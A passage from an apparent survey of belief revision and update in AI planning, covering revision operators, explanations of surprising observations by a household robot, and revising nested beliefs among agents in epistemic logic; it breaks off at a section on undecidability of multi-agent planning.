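Natural revision can fail even when there are only three possible worlds. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example, which we can illustrate with a machine that has a leak, a worn belt or both. A leak makes it drip and a worn belt makes it squeal. A mechanic can observe a drip or a squeal, but never the absence of one. If the machine only has a leak, she will only ever observe dripping, which is also compatible with both faults. She can therefore reach the right answer only if she considers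 "leak only" more plausible than "both" from the start. Likewise, she can identify a worn belt as the only fault only if she starts out considering "belt only" more plausible than "both".

Suppose the machine has both faults. With natural revision, a drip puts "leak only" on top, a squeal puts "belt only" on top, and the next drip puts "leak only" back. "Both" never reaches the top, because for each symptom a single fault always ranks higher. With hard update, one drip and one squeal leave "both" as the only world. With lexicographic revision, the same two observations put "both" on top, and it stays there.

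Baccini and colleagues show that natural revision still works in many cases. It always succeeds if each world has a finite set of observable facts that together hold in no other world, and the agent starts by ranking all worlds equally. The first condition is met whenever there are finitely many worlds and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true. If the mechanic could also establish that the machine is not squealing, natural revision would lead her to the right diagnosis.

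This guarantee no longer holds when some of the observations are false. Suppose the assistant starts with no opinions, the parcel is in room A, and the lift is broken. She first hears two false messages, "the lift works" and then "room B". Next she hears the correction "room A", and after that only "the lift is broken", repeatedly. This time she treats every message in the same way, according to her operator.

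| Operator | What she ends up believing about the room |
|---|---|
| Hard update | Nothing coherent, since no worlds remain |
| Lexicographic | Room A, which is right |
| Natural | No opinion |
| Restrained | Room B, which is wrong |

With hard update, the first message deletes the actual world. With natural revision, the messages about the room affect only the worlds in which the lift works, so they don't help once she accepts that it is broken. Baccini and colleagues use a sequence of the same form to show that natural revision can fail even when the agent receives a correction for every error.

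Restrained revision does even worse. The message "Room B" breaks the tie between the two worlds with a broken lift, so that B-broken ranks above A-broken. The correction moves A-works to the top, but it cannot reverse the order of the other two because they are no longer tied. When she hears about the lift, she goes back to believing the report that her informant withdrew, and further messages about the lift never change this. Booth and Meyer prove more generally that if an agent hears p, then not-p, and then something it would have disbelieved after either message, it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had never heard not-p. They present this as a way of preserving older information, but in this example the older information is wrong.

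Baltag and colleagues proved that lexicographic revision, unlike hard update and natural revision, remains universal when the stream contains only finitely many errors and the agent eventually receives a correction for each. This is the best argument for using lexicographic revision in a planner whose information is fallible, but it has limits.

The initial ordering has to be suitable. If the mechanic considers "both" more plausible than "leak only", neither lexicographic revision nor hard update will ever lead her to conclude that the machine only has a leak. With infinitely many worlds, a suitable ordering may need an endless series of ever more plausible worlds, which the usual definition of a plausibility model forbids. The planners described so far don't have this problem because they start from finitely many worlds.

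The messages also have to be about plain facts. Baltag and Smets show that true messages about the agent's own beliefs may never lead to a stable view. Suppose the parcel is in room C, but the assistant ranks room A as most plausible, then B, then C. Someone keeps telling her, "It is in room C, or you are wrong about whether it is in room A." She believes at first that the parcel is in A, so the most plausible room that fits the message is B, and natural revision moves B to the top of her ranking. She now believes the parcel is not in A, so the message would be false if the parcel were in B, and the most plausible room that fits is A. Her belief alternates between A and B forever, although the message is true every time.

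Finally, an agent may have to act before its beliefs converge on the truth, and it may never know that they have converged. Lexicographic revision removes no worlds, so even after the assistant has permanently settled on the right room, "try room A" is still only a strong plausibility plan. If she needs a strong plan, she must still be prepared to try both rooms.

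## Working out what an unexpected observation means

The office assistant could treat every surprise as evidence of where the parcel had been all along, because nobody moved it. An agent that changes its surroundings, and shares them with others, has more possible explanations to consider. Suppose a household robot believes it is holding a glass cup. It puts the cup on a table, fetches the teapot, comes back to pour the tea and sees no cup.

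| What went wrong | Where the cup is | What the robot should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Its initial belief was false: the gripper was empty | In the cupboard | Fetch the cup from the cupboard |
| Its action failed: the cup slipped as the robot let go | On the floor | Search under the table |
| The world changed: somebody cleared the table | In the dishwasher | Look in the dishwasher |
| Its sensor erred: the camera missed the glass | On the table | Look again from another angle |

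Choosing the wrong explanation can do more harm than a wasted trip. If the camera missed the cup and the robot concludes that somebody took it, the robot will fetch another cup and may knock over the first when it puts the second down. The explanation also affects later plans. A robot that thinks its gripper is greasy should clean it before handling more glass, while one that thinks somebody cleared the table should fetch the teapot before the cup next time.

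### Revision and update

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set of postulates suits every change of belief. An agent *revises* its beliefs when it gets new information about a world that has stayed the same, and *updates* them when the world has changed, as when a company raises an employee's salary by 5%.

*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis 2021) retells an example from earlier work. We can see through an open door that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and the light is too poor to tell which. We tell a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. When the robot has finished, we know that the book is not on the table, but what should we believe about the magazine?

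If we revise our beliefs with "the book is not on the table", we conclude that the magazine is on the table. The new information is compatible with what we believed, so the AGM postulates require us to keep all our beliefs, including the belief that either the book or the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table at the start, the magazine was on the floor, and it stayed there when the robot moved the book.

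If we update, we work out what the action would have done in each possible world. If the book was on the table, both things are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, it is still there. So we have no belief about where the magazine is, which is correct.

Now suppose the robot does nothing and a friend with a torch tells us the book is not on the table. Nothing has moved, so the magazine must be there, and this time revision is the right operation. Update would leave us unsure whether the magazine is there, because it allows that the book was on the table until a moment ago. The new sentence is the same in both cases, so an agent cannot choose the right operation from the sentence alone.

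Write [K] for the set of worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs K, and [φ] for the set of worlds where φ is true. The two operations are then

- **Revision:** [K∗φ] = min([φ], ≤_K)
- **Update:** [K⋄φ] = the union, over every world w in [K], of min([φ], ≤_w)

Revision picks the most plausible φ-worlds in a single ordering, while update gives each world w its own ordering and picks the φ-worlds closest to w.

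Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update do not guarantee the right answer even in their own example. Aravanis shows that they allow an ordering in which the world closest to "book on the table, magazine on the floor" is "book on the floor, magazine on the table", so an update that puts the book on the floor also puts the magazine on the table. The proposed remedy is a further postulate requiring an update to leave unchanged whatever the new information does not concern. Planners that use the product update already meet this condition for the effects of their own actions.

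When the household robot's camera shows no cup on the table, the robot accepts the observation whether it revises or updates its beliefs. If it revises, it concludes that the cup was never there, whereas if it updates, it concludes that the cup was there and has gone. A designer who builds in only one of these operations therefore chooses the explanation before the robot makes any observation.

### Revising the starting point

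The robot has both acted and observed, so it needs to combine update and revision. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) shows that updating after each action and revising after each observation, in order, can go wrong. Suppose an agent believes that she is holding litmus paper, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. She dips it into a beaker that contains one or the other, so she believes that the paper is now red or blue. Then she sees that it is still white. If she revises her latest belief by "the paper is white", the AGM postulates allow her to conclude that she is holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after a dip. She should conclude that it was never litmus paper, and that she still does not know what is in the beaker.

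The robot can make the same mistake. After letting go of the cup, it believes the cup is on the table. If it then sees no cup there, the most plausible remaining world may be one in which it is still holding the cup, even though it has just opened its gripper.

Hunter and Delgrande's solution is to revise the beliefs the agent had at the start and then work out again what its actions did. For the robot, this takes three steps:

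1. *Trace the observation back.* Find every initial state from which putting the cup down would lead to a table without a cup. If the cup was in the gripper, it would now be on the table. Only the state in which the cup was in the cupboard remains.
2. *Revise the initial beliefs.* The robot believed that it was holding the cup. It now believes that the cup was in the cupboard from the start.
3. *Project forward.* Opening an empty gripper changes nothing, so the cup is still in the cupboard.

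Let κ be the set of states the agent initially believes possible, A its action, and α the set of states that fit the observation. Let α⁻¹(A) be the set of states from which A leads to a state in α. The agent's new beliefs about the initial state are κ₀ = κ ∗ α⁻¹(A), and its new beliefs about the current state are κ₁ = κ₀ ⋄ A.

This guarantees that the agent ends up in a state that its actions could have produced. If the observation fits what the agent already expected, the method gives the same result as updating and revising in order. If no initial state could have led to the observation, the agent ignores it.

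When there are several observations, the agent works out what each one implies about the initial state and revises by all the resulting conditions together. Sometimes these conditions conflict. Suppose the robot looked at the table straight after letting go and saw the cup there. This look implies that the gripper held the cup, but the later look implies that it did not. Hunter and Delgrande let the designer rank observations by reliability, and the agent drops the least reliable ones until the rest are consistent. If the robot trusts recent observations most, it drops the earlier look and goes to the cupboard. If it trusts the earlier look more because that look was taken closer to the table, it drops the later one and concludes that the cup is still on the table.

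The method assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions have taken place and what they do, and that nothing else changes the world. An agent using it therefore never concludes that somebody took the cup, which is what most people would think after seeing the cup in place and then finding it gone. Hunter and Delgrande say that in realistic settings an agent should weigh the reliability of its record of actions against that of its observations.

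### Ranking the initial situations

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing change. A *situation* is a state of the world together with the history of actions that led to it. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues give each initial situation a number, with lower numbers for more plausible situations. Every later situation keeps the number of the one it came from. When the agent uses a sensor, it discards every situation in which the sensor would have given a different reading. It then believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations that remain.

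Actions in this account always have the same effect in the same state. To represent an action that may fail, the designer adds a hidden fact to the initial situation. Shapiro and colleagues use the example of telephoning a house where a cat is asleep: the call wakes the cat if the ringer is loud enough, and otherwise does not. For the robot, the hidden fact could be that its gripper is greasy:

| Initial situation | Number | Where the cup is after the robot lets go |
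|---|---|---|
| Cup in a clean gripper | 0 | On the table |
| Cup in a greasy gripper | 1 | On the floor |
| Empty gripper, cup in the cupboard | 2 | In the cupboard |

At first the robot believes that the cup is on the table. When it sees no cup there, it discards the top row and believes that the cup is on the floor. If it searches the floor and finds nothing, it discards the next row and goes to the cupboard.

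Because situations include their histories, the robot also has beliefs about its earlier beliefs. After looking at the table, it believes that it was wrong to think the cup was there. If the robot itself had picked up the cup from the table, it would believe that its earlier belief had been correct.

An agent can also be wrong about what its sensor has measured. In another example from Shapiro and colleagues, the lights are on in two rooms. The agent is in room 2 but believes that it is in room 1 and that the light there is off. Its sensor detects whether the light is on in the room it is actually in. The sensor reads "on", so the agent concludes that the light in room 1 is on. It then checks its location and discovers that it is in room 2, so the reading was about that room and it no longer has an opinion about room 1. When it goes to room 1 and uses the sensor again, it learns that the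 light is on. Its belief about this light has changed three times, although the light was on throughout. The robot would misread its camera in the same way if it had come back to the wrong table.

Shapiro and colleagues tried several schemes for changing the numbers as evidence comes in, and found that these schemes interfered with the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Under one of them, an agent could believe that a light was off and also predict that, after checking, it would believe that the light was on.

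The drawback of the fixed numbers is that they require accurate sensors. A single false reading can discard the actual situation, and a discarded situation never comes back. If no situation fits the readings, the agent's beliefs become inconsistent. Hunter and Delgrande prove that, for an action followed by a sensor reading, this account is a special case of their own method, which can also handle conflicting observations by dropping some of them. They mention a later version of the situation calculus account in which the agent explains conflicting readings by supposing that an action it did not perform has taken place. With that version, the robot could conclude that somebody took the cup.

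### Ranking whole histories

Friedman and Halpern rank complete histories, which they call *runs*. A run specifies the state of the world and the agent's information at every moment. The agent starts with a plausibility ordering over all runs, discards those that do not fit what it observes, and keeps the relative plausibility of the rest unchanged. This update is the counterpart of conditioning in probability theory.

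They illustrate it with an agent testing an electronic circuit. She considers a run more plausible the fewer faulty components it contains. If her test results could be due to a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or faults in both 2 and 7, she believes that either 1 or 3 is faulty, but not both. When a test rules out all her current explanations, every new explanation has more faults than the old ones.

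The robot can rank its histories in a similar way, but it should give some mishaps more weight than others, which Spohn's degrees of surprise allow. Suppose the designer gives "somebody clears the table" degree 1, a camera error 2, a slip 3 and an empty gripper 4, and adds the degrees when several of these happen. The history in which nothing goes wrong has degree 0, so the robot expects to find the cup. When it sees no cup, it believes that somebody cleared the table, and it looks in the dishwasher. If the cup isn't there, the robot suspects a camera error and looks at the table again. If it still sees no cup, a camera error explains this only if the camera failed twice, which has degree 4 if the errors are independent. A slip, with degree 3, is now the best explanation, so the robot searches the floor. If the camera misses the cup because clear glass is hard to see against a white tablecloth,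 the errors are not independent, and the robot learns very little from a second look from the same place. It would make sense to look at the table again before going to the dishwasher, since that takes almost no effort, but the ordering doesn't take effort into account.

Revision and update correspond to different initial orderings in this framework. An agent that revises is certain that the facts in question do not change. An agent that updates prefers histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, so it always explains a surprise by a recent change. This can be unreasonable. Suppose the robot was away all afternoon and the dishwasher ran at three. The cup is clean if it disappeared after lunch, but dirty if it disappeared just before the robot came back. An agent that updates has to assume the later time, even if the household always clears the table after lunch.

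Friedman and Halpern also show that much of the difference between revision and update comes from the language used to express beliefs. "The cup is on the table" can be true at noon and false at one o'clock, but "the cup is on the table at noon" never changes its truth value. If every statement includes a time, update comes very close to satisfying the AGM postulates for revision. In *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, Bonanno (2024) also finds that the two operations share most of their structure, but revision obeys stronger versions of two of the conditions on update. A robot whose beliefs include times therefore doesn't have to choose between revision and update, but it still has to decide which histories are more plausible.

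The worlds that the product update creates already record histories, but the action-priority rule restricts how a planner can rank them. Suppose "the cup slips", "somebody takes the cup" and "the camera misses the cup" are each less plausible than the normal event at that step. The rule compares the latest events first, so it favours histories in which the recent events were normal. After the robot sees no cup, its explanations therefore rank as follows, from most to least plausible:

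empty gripper < slip < somebody took it < camera error

The robot first concludes that its initial belief was wrong, no matter how often people clear the table. The designer could make "somebody takes the cup" as plausible as "nobody touches it", and the robot would then treat removal as the most plausible explanation for a missing cup. But the robot would also no longer expect to find the cup on its return, and "fetch the teapot, then pour the tea" would stop being a strong plausibility plan. If the designer uses degrees of surprise instead, the robot can expect to find the cup and still first suspect that somebody took it if it is gone. *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Fang and Liu, 2013) also gives priority to the ordering of actions, so the same restriction applies when an agent is unsure which of several actions took place.

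The three accounts make different assumptions about what can go wrong after the start:

| Account | Can the agent's actions fail? | Can something else change the world? | Can sensors err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Delgrande | No | No | Yes, and the agent drops the least reliable observations |
| Shapiro and colleagues | Only because of a hidden fact that held at the start | No | No |
| Friedman and Halpern | Yes, if the designer includes such histories | Yes, if the designer includes such histories | Yes, if the designer includes such histories |

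Friedman and Halpern's account is the only one of the three that can represent all four explanations of the missing cup. It also requires the most from the designer, who has to specify which combinations of mishaps are more plausible than others. The number of histories grows with every step, and the conditioning rule assumes that the agent remembers all its observations and knows what time it is. Hunter and Delgrande's simpler method may be enough where people never come in and the machinery is reliable, as in a sealed laboratory.

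### A program that infers hidden events

In May 2005 the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected as it crossed a dune. They could not fully see the ground around it, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and planned how to free it. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) uses this case to introduce an algorithm that draws such inferences automatically.

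The algorithm keeps an explanation of everything that has happened so far, consisting of the agent's actions, its observations and the events it believes took place. Events are automatic. They occur whenever their preconditions hold, so the agent can fail to predict one only if it is wrong about a hidden fact. When a new observation contradicts the explanation, the algorithm tries three kinds of repair:

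- It adds an event that would account for the observation.
- It removes an event that it had assumed, and supposes that one of the event's preconditions was false.
- It supposes that a hidden fact was different at the start.

Each repair may create new contradictions, which the algorithm then repairs. It looks for an explanation with as few changes as possible. For example, suppose a rover tries to drive east but observes that it has not moved. The algorithm removes the event "the rover moves". One precondition of that event is that there is no sand pit at the rover's location, so the algorithm assumes that a pit has been there all along. The rover can now plan to dig itself out.

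An agent using the algorithm first assumes that every hidden fact is false. Molineaux and his co-authors defend this assumption by pointing out that a rover expecting pits everywhere might never move. As in Andersen's default planning, the agent considers unlikely possibilities only after a surprise.

They tested this agent on 25 randomly generated problems in each of two simulated settings. In one, three rovers had to cross a grid with hidden sand, pits and wind. In the other, three satellites had to take eight pictures despite hidden causes of malfunction, such as fuel leaks. They compared the agent with an otherwise identical one that replanned after every failed prediction but did not try to explain the failure.

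| Setting | Goals achieved without explanations | Goals achieved with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Satellites | 52.5% | 76.0% |

Both differences were statistically significant. In the rover setting, Molineaux and his co-authors also varied how common the hidden obstacles were. With no obstacles, both agents achieved every goal. When each kind of obstacle had a 30% chance of being present at each location, the agent that explained its failures achieved about 50% more goals than the other.

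Explaining failures helps in these settings because the rover stays stuck in a pit until it digs itself out, and an agent that does not infer the pit can only keep trying to drive. Molineaux and colleagues designed both settings so that hidden facts would trigger events, and they did not compare their agent with other planners because they knew of none that could handle such problems. The experiments therefore show that explaining a failure can be much better than only replanning after it, but they do not test whether an agent can choose correctly among all the explanations of a missing cup. The algorithm assumes every observation is accurate, so it could not attribute a missing cup to a camera error. When two explanations need equally few changes, the agent adopts whichever comes first in its list, even if the other is more plausible.

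## What happens when another agent's false belief is corrected

A planner that works with people has to predict how they will revise their beliefs, whereas the household robot only had to correct its own. Suppose Anna believes that the meeting room door is closed when it is open. To correct her belief, a robot plans to have her walk past and look. In the standard model of several agents' beliefs, this plan makes Anna believe every statement, including that the door is closed.

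### The standard model of belief

The standard model is a set of possible worlds connected by arrows, with separate arrows for each agent. At a given world, Anna believes whatever is true in all the worlds to which her arrows from there lead. Logicians call the resulting logic KD45, after its axioms. K says that an agent's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, and each of the other three corresponds to a condition on the arrows:

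| Axiom | Formula | Condition on Anna's arrows | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | At least one arrow leaves every world | Her beliefs are consistent |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u | If she believes something, she believes that she believes it |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If arrows lead from w to v and to u, one leads from v to u | If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not |

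KD45 doesn't require beliefs to be true, so the worlds compatible with Anna's beliefs may not include the actual one. *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) combines KD45 with a stronger logic for knowledge, in which an agent always considers the actual world possible.

A single model can represent everyone's beliefs, including nested ones. Anna believes that Ben believes φ if φ is true in every world reached by following one of her arrows and then one of his. Thielscher and Son explain that planners use a single model for efficiency, because they can predict a plan's effects by updating it one action at a time. But the arrows lead only to worlds that fit an agent's present beliefs. Unlike a plausibility ordering, they do not record what the agent would believe if those beliefs turned out to be wrong.

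### How the model breaks

Let w be the actual world, where the door is open, and v a world where it is closed. Anna's arrows lead from w to v and from v to itself. Looking at the door has two possible events, "sees it open" and "sees it closed", and she can tell them apart. The product update for this kind of model works as follows:

1. *Pair worlds with events.* Only (w, sees it open) and (v, sees it closed) satisfy the preconditions. The first is the new actual world.
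2. *Draw Anna's arrows.* An arrow leads from one pair to another if arrows connect both the worlds and the events. From the new actual world, an arrow would have to go to v paired with "sees it open".
3. *Check that the target exists.* It does not, because the door is closed in v. No arrow leaves the actual world.

Anna believes whatever is true in all the worlds her arrows reach. They now reach none, so she believes every statement and its negation. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) shows the same problem when someone believes she locked her office door and a trusted colleague tells her it was open. No later event can make such beliefs consistent again, because an event can only produce new arrows from existing ones.

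The goal "Anna believes that the door is open" is now satisfied, but so is every other goal of the form "Anna believes φ". Suppose the robot wants her to believe that the meeting has moved to room 12. The planner can return the one-step plan "have Anna look at the door". This plan is valid in the model because the contradiction makes her believe everything, including that the meeting has moved. It will fail in practice because the real Anna will see an open door and go to the old room. Any later step that requires Anna to believe something will also appear possible.

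A designer could add "Anna's beliefs are consistent" to the goal. This rules out the bogus plan for room 12, but it also rules out a plan that obviously works: having her look at the door to learn that it is open.

Another option is to let agents ignore whatever contradicts their beliefs, like the sceptical hearers that van Ditmarsch describes. This may be reasonable when a report is doubtful, but it would also make Anna keep believing that the door is closed while she looks straight through it. In *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2015) instead restrict the starting models and the events, and prove that updates within these limits preserve KD45. If Anna's false belief falls outside the limits, the planner still needs a way to revise it.

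### Revising one agent in a shared model

Thielscher and Son treat revision separately from sensing because sensing can only show an agent what is true, and an agent can also come to believe something false. They revise the shared model with a statement of the form B_a φ, which means that agent a now believes the plain factual claim φ, whatever the reason.

They first define *expansion*, which adds a belief without removing any. Suppose neither Anna nor Ben knows whether the door is open, and Anna privately learns that it is. Deleting her arrows to the closed-door worlds would also change what Ben believes about her, because his beliefs about her beliefs depend on the same arrows. Expansion therefore copies the model, deletes Anna's arrows to closed-door worlds in the copy, and adds a new actual world. From that world, Ben's arrows lead into the original model, where Anna is still unsure,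 and Anna's arrows lead only to open-door worlds in the copy. Anna now believes that the door is open, and Ben's beliefs are unchanged.

In this construction, Ben's arrows inside the copy lead to other copied worlds, where Anna already believes that the door is open. Anna therefore wrongly believes that Ben has noticed her discovery. *Private Expansion and Revision in Multi-Agent Settings* (Caridroit, Konieczny and colleagues) avoids this error by sending Ben's arrows from the copied worlds back to the original model, so that Anna correctly believes that Ben still thinks she is unsure.

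If Anna believed that the door was closed, expansion leaves her with no arrows, just as looking did. Revision must avoid this, and Thielscher and Son specify how by generalising the AGM postulates, with three main changes.

- *Only first-degree beliefs count in comparisons.* These are beliefs about plain facts. A model with a designated actual world settles every formula, including those about what agents do not believe. If comparisons covered all formulas, one model's set of true formulas could be contained in another's only if the two were identical.
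- *Consistency becomes two postulates.* The first says that an agent who revises by a consistent statement ends up with consistent beliefs. The second says that everyone else whose beliefs were consistent keeps them consistent.
- *Inclusion and Vacuity leave nested beliefs open.* If φ does not contradict Anna's beliefs, her first-degree beliefs and Ben's must be the same as after expansion. But Ben may change his mind about what Anna believes.

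The second consistency postulate is necessary because an operator could otherwise repair Anna's beliefs by wrecking Ben's.

### Full-meet revision

The simplest operator that meets all these conditions is *full-meet revision*. If the new belief does not contradict what the agent believes, the operator expands the model. If it does, the operator first replaces the whole model with one in which it is common knowledge that nobody has any opinions, then expands the new model.

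Thielscher and Son prove that this operator satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. They also adapt the repeated-revision postulates to messages that may reach different agents. Of these, full-meet revision satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4, but not DP2 or Independence.

An example shows why Independence fails. Ben believes that it is dry outside, and Anna has no opinion about the door. Someone tells Anna that the door is open, and then someone tells Ben that it is raining. The second message contradicts Ben's belief, so the operator starts again from the model without opinions, and Anna loses her belief that the door is open. If the goal is for Anna to believe that the door is open and for Ben to believe that it is raining, telling Ben and then Anna is a valid plan, but telling Anna and then Ben is not.

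DP2 fails for a similar reason. Suppose Anna has no opinion about the door and someone tells her first that it is open, then that it is closed. The correction makes Ben forget the weather, but he would not forget it if Anna were told only that the door is closed. Thielscher and Son prove that such an intermediate step can remove beliefs but never add any.

The empty model also gives agents new nested beliefs. If Anna and Ben both believed that the door was closed, and Anna learns that it is open, Ben comes to believe, falsely and without reason, that she has no opinion about the door. Thielscher and Son call the operator too strong for practical purposes and use it mainly to show that the AGM postulates and most of the other postulates can hold at the same time.

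### Changing the worlds an agent considers possible

Their next two operators use event models that change which worlds Anna considers possible without changing the real door. If Anna considers an open door possible, the first operator, ∗ev, *filters* out the closed-door worlds. If she is certain that the door is closed, it *rewrites* each world she considers possible, changing "closed" to "open" and as little else as the rules of the domain allow. The second operator, ∗rb, always rewrites. Neither affects Ben's beliefs about plain facts, and Anna's beliefs stay consistent if they were consistent before.

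Thielscher and Son report these results for repeated revision, with the conditions for ∗ev applying to messages about single facts:

| Postulate | Full-meet | ∗ev | ∗rb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | Yes | If the agent does not reject the second message after the first | Yes |
| DP2 | Only in one direction | If the agent already believed one of the two messages | Yes |
| DP3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DP4 | Yes | If the agent's beliefs were consistent | Yes |
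| Independence | No | If the agent's beliefs were consistent | Yes |

The condition on DP2 matters. Suppose Anna does not know whether the door is open, but believes that the alarm is on exactly when the door is closed. A colleague tells her that the door is open, so ∗ev removes the world in which the door is closed and the alarm is on. He then corrects himself and says that the door is closed. Only the open-door world is left for the operator to rewrite, so Anna comes to believe that the door is closed and the alarm is off. If he had told her the truth at first, she would have believed that the alarm was on.

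Thielscher and Son identify this loss of worlds as one of two main difficulties. The other is how to handle false beliefs at all. They suggest that a solution may need an ordering over models. A plausibility ordering solves Anna's problem because it keeps the world where the alarm is active as a fallback.

They also state that both event-model operators satisfy all the generalised AGM postulates, but two small cases appear to contradict this. The first is the earlier example of a table with either a book or a magazine on it. If a friend says that the book is not there, Vacuity requires us to conclude that the magazine is there. ∗rb instead rewrites the world with the book into one with an empty table, so we have no opinion about the magazine. It treats the correction as a change in the world, as belief update does.

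∗ev handles this case correctly because it filters worlds, but it can violate Subexpansion when it has to rewrite them. Suppose Anna believes that the door is closed and that the light is on exactly when the caretaker is in. If she learns that the door is open and then that the light is on, she concludes that the caretaker is in. If she learns both facts at once, ∗ev changes both of her worlds so that the door is open and the light is on, but the caretaker is still in according to one world and out according to the other. She therefore has no belief about whether he is in, although Subexpansion requires her to believe that he is. Caridroit and colleagues avoid both problems by applying an ordinary AGM operator to the agent's factual beliefs as a whole.

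The nested beliefs are also wrong. In both event models, Anna's arrows lead from the revised worlds back to the old ones, so after learning that the door is open, she believes it is open but also believes that she believes it is closed. This violates axiom 4. In ∗ev, Ben also has no arrows from the revised worlds, so Anna believes that Ben believes everything. The original breakdown now occurs one level up, in Anna's beliefs about Ben's beliefs, and any goal of the form "Anna believes that Ben believes φ" is trivially satisfied.

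The postulates cover only first-degree beliefs, so they do not rule out these errors. The errors are easy to repair by keeping Anna's arrows among the revised worlds and making Ben's lead from there to the old ones, as in the event model of Caridroit and colleagues. But satisfying the postulates is not enough when a planner's goals involve nested beliefs. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for nested beliefs to future work because they find it harder to justify how those beliefs should change.

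### Ranking worlds that include other agents' beliefs

Aucher (2010), in *Generalizing AGM to a Multi-agent Setting*, avoids the problem of the shared model by describing everything from one agent's point of view. Each of that agent's possible worlds specifies both the facts and what the other agents believe. The agent ranks these worlds by plausibility. After receiving a message, it believes whatever holds in the most plausible worlds where the message is true. Aucher proves that the link between AGM postulates and orderings still holds in this multi-agent setting.

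This method can also handle messages about beliefs, whereas the methods of Thielscher and Son and of Caridroit and colleagues allow only messages about plain facts. In Aucher's example, an agent does not know whether p is true and thinks that A does not know either. Someone tells the agent privately that A believes p. The agent now believes that A believes p, but still has no opinion about p itself, because A could be wrong. The agent still believes that A thinks the agent is unsure about p, since A knows nothing about the message.

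However, the method describes only one agent's beliefs. A planner that has to predict what both Anna and Ben will do would need a separate model for each, and would need to update the models together as the plan proceeds.

Multi-agent plausibility models combine a shared model with fallback worlds. If Anna considers the closed-door world more plausible than the open-door one, seeing that the door is open removes the first and leaves the second. Her beliefs stay consistent as long as she never ruled out the actual world. However, the designer has to specify in advance how each agent would revise her beliefs. Thielscher and Son call this a main difference from their own approach, in which agents have no such revision policies.

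Belardinelli and Zhang show that plausibility models cannot represent every change of belief. Suppose the robot wants Anna to check the door herself, which she will do only if she is unsure whether it is open. The robot tells her that the door *might* be open, hoping to make her unsure. She would then have to consider an open-door world and a closed-door world equally plausible, with no world more plausible. Under the action-priority rule, two new worlds are tied only if the old worlds were tied and the events were tied. Anna ranked the old worlds differently, so no event that leaves the facts unchanged can make her unsure.

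They propose an operation for the standard model instead. If an agent believes φ, the announcement that φ might be false gives it arrows to every world in the model where φ is false. If the agent does not believe φ, nothing changes. This makes Anna unsure about the door, so an ordinary announcement that it is open would no longer leave her without arrows. But the operation can add too many arrows. If the model includes a world in which a burglar has forced the door, she also starts to consider a burglary possible.

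### Private and observed corrections

When Anna learns something privately, Ben's beliefs should stay the same. It is less clear what should happen to her beliefs about him. Caridroit and colleagues require them to stay exactly the same. Suppose Anna does not know whether the door is open, but believes that Ben can see it and therefore knows. If she learns that it is open, she should conclude that Ben believes it is open. That would violate their postulate, because she previously had no opinion about whether Ben believed it was open or closed.

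Aucher requires only that Anna keep her existing beliefs about agents the message does not concern, which lets her draw the conclusion. He also considers the converse requirement, that she form no new beliefs about them, but finds it unsuitable for revision because new information may rule out some of the earlier possibilities.

Even the weaker requirement can give the wrong answer when Anna was mistaken. Suppose she believed that the door was closed and that Ben believed this too, and she then learns that it is open. If she thinks Ben relied on the same out-of-date notice as she did, she should still believe that he thinks the door is closed, and conclude that he is wrong. If she thinks he has been standing in front of the door, she should conclude that he has known all along that it is open. A plausibility ordering can represent either view, depending on which open-door world she ranks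 as more plausible.

Ben's beliefs depend on what he observes. Suppose both agents believe that the door is closed, and each believes that the other believes it too.

| How Anna learns that the door is open | What Ben then believes about the door | What Ben believes that Anna believes |
|---|---|---|
| She looks while Ben is away | It is closed | It is closed |
| Ben sees her look, but cannot see the door | It is closed | It is closed |
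| Ben hears a colleague tell her and sees her accept it, but thinks the colleague is wrong | It is closed | It is open |
| The colleague tells them both, and both accept it | It is open | It is open |

In the second case, watching Anna look does not show Ben that she has changed her mind. He expects her to see a closed door, so he assumes she has confirmed what they both believed. If the goal is for Ben to realise that she has changed her mind, the plan must include letting him see her reaction or telling him.

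The postulates of Caridroit and colleagues describe the first case. Thielscher and Son's postulates also allow the third case, because they let Ben change his nested beliefs. Neither set covers the last case as a single revision, because Ben also changes his own belief about the door.

Correcting two agents' beliefs privately does not have the same effect as correcting them publicly. If the robot sends Anna and Ben separate messages, both learn that the door is open, but each still believes that the other thinks it is closed. Suppose they have to carry a table through the door together, and each will go there only if they expect the other to come. After the private messages, both wait somewhere else, although neither has a false belief about the door. A plan in which the robot tells them together is valid.

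## Planners that compute with nested beliefs that can be revised

We can easily check that telling Anna and Ben together reaches the goal. Finding such a plan is harder, because Bolander and Andersen proved that with several agents, no procedure can always determine whether one exists. Programs that plan with nested beliefs must therefore restrict the problem, and the choice of restriction affects how they can correct a false belief.

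### Why planners have to restrict the problem

One proof of this result uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer. It has two counters that hold whole numbers and a list of instructions for adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1 from it, or jumping to another instruction if it is zero. No procedure can determine for every such machine whether it halts.

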